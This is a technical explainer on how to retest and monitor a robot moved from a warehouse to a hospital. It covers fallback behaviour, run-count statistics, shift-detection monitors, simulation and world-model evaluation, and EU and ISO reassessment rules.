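An attendant who walks beside the robot can free it when it gets stuck and keep children away from it, but is less useful for stopping it in an emergency. If the attendant takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 1.5 metres before it starts to brake. The hospital should log every intervention as a failure. Otherwise, if the attendant prevents all the collisions in a retest, the results will not show whether the robot can avoid them on its own.

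When an alarm goes off in the middle of a run, the robot needs a response it can carry out within seconds, such as a minimal risk manoeuvre. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) argue that the equipment a car needs to handle its own failures without a driver depends on the manoeuvre. After the same fault, a car that continues at reduced speed may need different hardware from one that only has to stop safely. They also check sensing by direction, since a car might still detect other vehicles well overall but have lost its view of the side it needs to pull over to. Their case study uses made-up numbers, so it illustrates the reasoning but doesn't validate any real design.

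### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a good default for a slow, wheeled robot with an empty platform. For many other machines it isn't.

A robot arm passing a tray of glass vials over a patient's bed needs power to hold the tray. If the emergency stop cuts power to the gripper, the tray may fall on the patient. If the stop locks the arm in place, the tray stays above the patient until somebody removes it.

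A drone that switches off its motors in flight will fall. Hovering drains the battery, and landing requires clear ground and a sensor that can confirm the ground is clear.

An automated car that stops in a live motorway lane endangers the people behind it. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 97 metres to stop. Fog may be why the automated car stopped, and if it cuts visibility to 60 metres, that driver can't avoid a crash by braking alone.

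The hospital robot is slow, but it can still block a bed on its way to surgery or stop in the path of a fire door. The right fallback therefore depends on where the robot is and what it is carrying. The robot has to determine both using sensors that the alarm may have just given reason to doubt.

### Testing the fallback

A robot's fallback behaviour also has its own evaluated environment, and may be unsafe outside it. Suppose the fallback is to pull over to the nearest wall and stop, and the makers tested it in wide warehouse aisles. In a hospital corridor, unsteady patients hold on to handrails along the walls, so the robot could trap someone.

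Engineers can test the fallback by triggering alarms at random points along the robot's routes. If 59 independent tests all succeed, they can claim with 95% confidence that the fallback works at least 95% of the time in those conditions.

A fallback that tries to rescue the task also needs a comparison group. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested a monitor and a learned corrector on a VLA in four simulated tasks, with 972 pairs of runs per task. The corrector raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points in one task and made no detectable difference in the other three. In the task where it helped, it rescued 63.5% of the runs that had failed without it. But running the policy again without the corrector rescued 43.2% of them, presumably because the policy's behaviour is partly random, so only about 20 percentage points of the rescue rate were due to the corrector.

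### How many runs a retest needs

Suppose the robot has a failure rate of p and makes n independent runs. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 clean runs support the claim that the rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. Each failure makes the claim more expensive:

| Failures seen | Runs needed to claim a rate below 1% | Runs needed to claim a rate below 0.1% |
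|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

At ten minutes per run, 299 runs take about 50 hours and 3,000 runs take three weeks of continuous driving. If the team sees one failure in 299 runs and stops there, it can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.6%.

A small demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, even if every run succeeds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that after 20 successes in 20 runs, the lower limit of the two-sided 95% interval for the true success rate is 83.2%. A failure rate of almost 17% is therefore still compatible with that result.

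The test is also hard to pass even for a robot that meets the requirement. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, a robot has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. After a first failure, the team may be tempted to continue to 473 runs and make the same claim if there isn't a second. This gives the robot two chances to pass, so a robot with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The team should therefore fix the number of runs and the permitted number of failures in advance. If engineers retrain the policy after a failure, the count of runs goes back to zero.

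Some statistical methods allow a team to stop testing early. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents one for comparing two policies at a confidence level chosen beforehand. The method distinguished between policies sooner when it used graded measures of task progress instead of success or failure.

### Why repeated runs in one room count for less

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. Runs in the same room share a floor, lamps and furniture, so if one goes well, the next probably will too. *Physical AI* notes that shared operators and continuous operation can also make runs dependent.

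*RoboVAST* (2026) tested navigation software in many variants of each scenario, with 20 runs per variant. In its safety dataset, 10,065 of 25,966 runs failed, and 94% of the failures came from variants in which all 20 runs failed. For those variants, the last 19 runs added almost nothing to the first. In another dataset, which included sensor dropout and noise, only 33% of the failures came from such variants, so repeats were more informative.

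A common rule of thumb converts n related runs into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each room and ρ is the correlation between results in the same room. With ρ = 0.2 and no failures, 300 runs are worth very different amounts:

| How the team spreads 300 runs | Equivalent independent runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
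| 300 runs in 1 room | 5 | 45% |
| 30 runs in each of 10 rooms | 44 | 7% |
| 3 runs in each of 100 rooms | 214 | 1.4% |
| 1 run in each of 300 rooms | 300 | 1.0% |

These figures are rough, partly because nobody knows ρ in advance and it can't be estimated from a test without failures. But the table shows why a team with a fixed budget should usually test in more rooms instead of repeating runs in the same one.

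The choice of test rooms matters too. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) draws its test scenes at random and averages over attempts, tasks and scenes, so the score describes a whole population of scenes instead of a few hand-picked ones. The hospital could do the same by listing every corridor and shift and sampling them according to how often the robot works in each. Purely random draws might include few difficult spots. In the RoboVAST tests, failures were most common at corners, doorways and near walls, and rare in open areas and straight hallways. The hospital could run extra tests at doorways and then reweight the results.

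### Checking new costs against a certified limit

A full retest starts from nothing. Farid and colleagues instead use the robot's earlier performance as a yardstick, and raise an alarm when its results in the new place contradict it. Their method from 2021 is an early example of this idea in robot learning. It has five steps:

1. Before seeing any data, choose a starting distribution over possible policies. Train it on m sampled environments, then draw one policy from the result.
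2. Calculate an upper limit C̄ on that policy's average cost in environments like those.
3. Run the policy in n new environments and calculate the average cost there, C′.
4. If C′ is above C̄, calculate how likely such a high average would be if the new environments were no worse than the old ones. This probability is at most exp(−2n(C′ − C̄)²).
5. Raise an alarm if the result is below a chosen level, such as 5%.

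The limit in step 2 comes from PAC-Bayes theory:

C̄ = C_S + √R, where R = (D₂ + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)) / 2m

C_S is the average cost in training, D₂ measures how far training moved the distribution from its starting point, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong.

In the first experiment, a robot arm learned to grasp mugs from 500 simulated examples. A successful grasp scored 0 and a failed one scored 1. Farid and colleagues report a limit of 0.1 with δ = 1%. For those numbers, the formula gives a √R of at least 0.14, so the reported limit probably comes from a tighter version of the bound.

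The team then tested the arm with bowls instead of mugs. The method raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and three on the real robot. If bowls were no harder than mugs, the probability of three failures in three attempts would be at most exp(−2 × 3 × 0.9²), or 0.8%. When the team spread the mugs over a larger area, the method raised an alarm on the real robot at a range of 0.5 m.

In the second experiment, a drone flew between obstacles in ten trials per setting, and the cost rose as it got closer to an obstacle. A fan then added wind of up to about 5 m/s, and the method detected the change when the fan was at full strength. The policy's depth images contained no sign of the wind, which makes this result especially relevant to the hospital's polished floor.

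The cost-based method also rarely flagged a harmless change. In a simulated setting with four randomly placed obstacles, the drone's average cost was almost the same as in training. The method flagged 0.1% of the test sets, while two standard novelty detectors flagged 100% and 98.6%.

But ten flights through a real obstacle course with narrower gaps weren't enough to decide, because they produced a confidence of only 0.81, below the alarm threshold of 0.95.

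Rare accidents are a bigger problem. If the hospital uses the upper limit of 1% from the warehouse tests as C̄, the formula in step 4 would raise an alarm only after 14 collisions in 100 runs. An exact binomial test would need 4, which is better but still unacceptable. The drone's cost function is more useful because it counts near misses. The hospital could give a run a cost of 0 if the robot stays at least half a metre from everyone, and a cost that rises towards 1 as it gets closer.

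The method can also declare that the new environments are no worse than the old ones, but only if the new costs fall clearly below a lower limit, C_S − √R. For a robot that rarely fails, this limit is zero or negative. Because a run's cost can't be negative, the method can never make this declaration for such a robot, although it can still raise the alarm.

Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their method works on a batch of results instead of a continuous stream, and that the robot has to incur the costs before the method can use them. They suggest using predicted costs in future. Work on sequential monitoring has since dealt with the batch limitation.

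### Following results as they arrive

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed the method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* for continuous use. "Risk" here means the average of a chosen loss, such as the share of deliveries with a near miss. The monitor calculates an upper limit U on the risk in the old setting. After each new outcome it updates a lower limit Lₜ on the risk in the new setting, and it raises an alarm when

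Lₜ > U + ε

The tolerance ε is the largest increase the users are willing to ignore. Lₜ comes from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all valid at once with a chosen probability, so the guarantee on false alarms holds however often the hospital checks. With an ordinary confidence interval, the false-alarm rate in the paper's simulations quickly exceeded the intended 10%.

With a suitable type of confidence sequence, the guarantee also holds while conditions in the new setting keep drifting. The method then tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so after months of good runs, a recent deterioration can have little effect on the average. The hospital could avoid this by starting a new test at regular intervals, but this would cause more false alarms.

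The experiments used artificial data and small images, not robots. They again showed that a change's appearance can be a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. Shifting handwritten digits sideways arguably looked least harmful to a person, but it reduced the network's accuracy most. Of three levels of fog in photographs, only the heaviest was consistently harmful.

Even an ideal sequential method is slow to detect an excess of rare events. Suppose the acceptable collision rate is 1% and the true rate in the hospital is 3%. An ideal test designed with both rates known would need roughly 250 runs to reach a 5% alarm level, and by then the robot would have hit seven or eight people. If near misses have an acceptable rate of 5% and a true rate of 15%, an ideal test for them needs only about 50 runs, or one day of deliveries.

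The method also needs a label for each outcome it counts, though the label can arrive late. A bump sensor can label some contacts and a lidar can measure distances, but the data may not show that a patient stepped back in fright. If staff report only the bad runs they notice, the measured rate will depend on how observant they are. It would be better for someone to review a random sample of recordings, including those of uneventful deliveries.

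*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a second model's estimate of the errors in place of labels. This is risky when the system moves to a new building, because the relation between inputs and errors may have changed.

### Combining real runs with simulated ones

Simulated runs cost little and hurt nobody, but a simulator is never quite right. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real runs to correct it. They simulate many environments and repeat a random selection on the real robot. In the simplest version,

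real score ≈ average of the extra simulations + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose 90% of 700 simulated deliveries succeed. Another 60 deliveries are run both in simulation and in reality, and 88% succeed in simulation but only 80% in reality. The simulator overestimated success by 8 points, so subtracting 8 from the original 90% gives a corrected estimate of 82%. This method, called SureSim, also gives a confidence interval that remains valid even if the simulator is poor.

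The team tried it on a real robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. The savings depended on how well the paired results agreed:

| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, new objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

Adding more simulations won't help in the last case. Simulation helps only when the differences between paired real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5. Removing one difficult starting position eliminated the entire benefit, because the simulated scores distinguished hard positions from easy ones but didn't predict the smaller variations among the easy ones.

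The savings cover only robot time, not the team's work building 3D models of the objects, scanning the background and matching the cameras. The guarantee also requires the real and simulated objects to come from the same population, but the extra simulated objects came from a separate online collection. Badithela and colleagues filtered out objects with no real counterpart, which helps, but the correction won't remove the bias if the remaining objects are easier to grasp than the real ones.

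Simulation can replace far more real tests when it closely matches reality. *Sim2Val* (2025) rebuilt recorded driving scenes in a simulator and compared measurements such as the closest distance to another vehicle. At intersections, the correlation between simulated and real measurements was 0.995, and 138 real scenes combined with 781 simulated ones were as informative as 807 real scenes. With a perfect simulator, the combined set would have been as informative as 919 real scenes.

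Sim2Val uses control variates, a standard method for reducing the variance of an estimate by using a correlated quantity. Badithela and colleagues warn that intervals computed this way can be too narrow when there are few real runs. In their tests, intervals based on more simulated runs contained the true value less often.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine simulators with the betting idea. For each possible value of the robot's true score, a gambler bets against that value, using simulators to set the size and direction of the bets. Only real runs determine whether the bets win. When a gambler's wealth reaches 20, the method rules out that value, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval. The team can stop testing at any time. A bad simulator leads to bad bets, which widen the interval but don't make it wrong, as long as the real runs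 are independent and come from the same conditions. So far, Chen and Weng have shown this only on synthetic examples. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, had earlier applied the parent method to a real arm's pick-and-place accuracy, but that method gives a single estimate, not an interval.

Even with these methods, supporting a claim about rare collisions takes a lot of testing. With the diffusion policy, SureSim reduced the width of a 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. An interval this wide is useful for estimating how often a robot completes its task, but it is much too wide to check whether the robot hits someone in 1% of runs.

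### World models as test environments

A world model that predicts video can replace a hand-built simulator, so engineers could start a test from a photograph of a hospital room. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes that such a test should preserve the ranking of policies, their success rates and their "risk profile", but its central measure, agreement on success, covers only the first two.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the best result so far, a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. It covered six policies, with 90 real sessions per policy. A world model generated a video of each session, and GPT-5 judged whether the robot in the video had succeeded. But the world model received the policy's complete sequence of actions in advance, so the policy never had to react to the generated images. This is easier than running the policy inside the world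 model, and if the actions came from the real sessions, the method has not yet replaced any real sessions. Correlation also can't detect a constant bias, since it would still be 0.983 if every predicted success rate were 20 points too high.

Several other studies suggest that the bias is often optimistic:

- In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tended to make tasks easier than they were in reality. The comparison used only five real runs per task and policy.
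- *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier world models invented successful grasps where the grasp had failed. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator instead of real robots.
- In *WorldFailBench* (2026), the world model that agreed best with the reference on success rates had a correlation of 0.597. For failures of planning it was 0.456, and for failures of execution 0.348.

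A world model that overestimates success is unsuitable for testing safety. If it predicts a successful delivery when the robot would drop the tray, the hospital misses a failure it needs to know about. For now, world models seem most useful for choosing which real tests to do first. A correction like SureSim's could remove an average bias, but only with paired real and simulated runs from the new building, and it would do little to reduce real testing where predictions match real outcomes as poorly as in WorldFailBench.

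### When the law requires a new assessment

The main rules require a new assessment when the machine or its declared purpose changes. Moving the machine to a different building often triggers a new assessment only indirectly.

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery, including a new conformity assessment. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer hadn't planned and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also make certain further protective measures necessary, such as a new protective device that requires changes to the safety control system. Moving an unmodified robot from a warehouse to a hospital doesn't meet this definition by itself, but adding a scanner and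 rewiring the emergency stop to protect patients may well do so.

An older EU directive on work equipment (2009/104/EC) comes closer to requiring new checks when the site changes. Where safety depends on how equipment is installed, employers must have a competent person inspect it after assembly at a new location. However, the directive protects workers, and the inspection covers correct installation and operation, which is much less than a statistical retest.

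The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification, which includes a change to the intended purpose for which it was assessed. The intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" in the provider's instructions. If those instructions describe a warehouse with trained staff, moving the system to a hospital ward could therefore change its intended purpose, even if the software stays the same. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet started to apply in October 2026, and not every robot will count as high-risk.

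Automated cars are approved by vehicle type. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a manufacturer must notify the approval authority of changes to the type, and the authority decides whether the changes require a new approval. Driving an unchanged car in another city isn't a change to its type. Loba and colleagues point out that international regulation also requires a safety argument for the type approval of automated vehicles. Keeping that argument up to date could reveal changes on the road even when the vehicle stays the same.

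ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but they cover the place of use in more detail. ISO 10218-2, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot applications, meaning the robot together with its tools, task and surroundings, so a new task or layout should prompt a review of the risk assessment. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, sets requirements for the zones where the trucks operate. It doesn't cover the additional hazards of public areas, for which it refers to ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. A delivery robot that met ISO 3691-4 in the warehouse would need a further assessment before it worked among patients and visitors.
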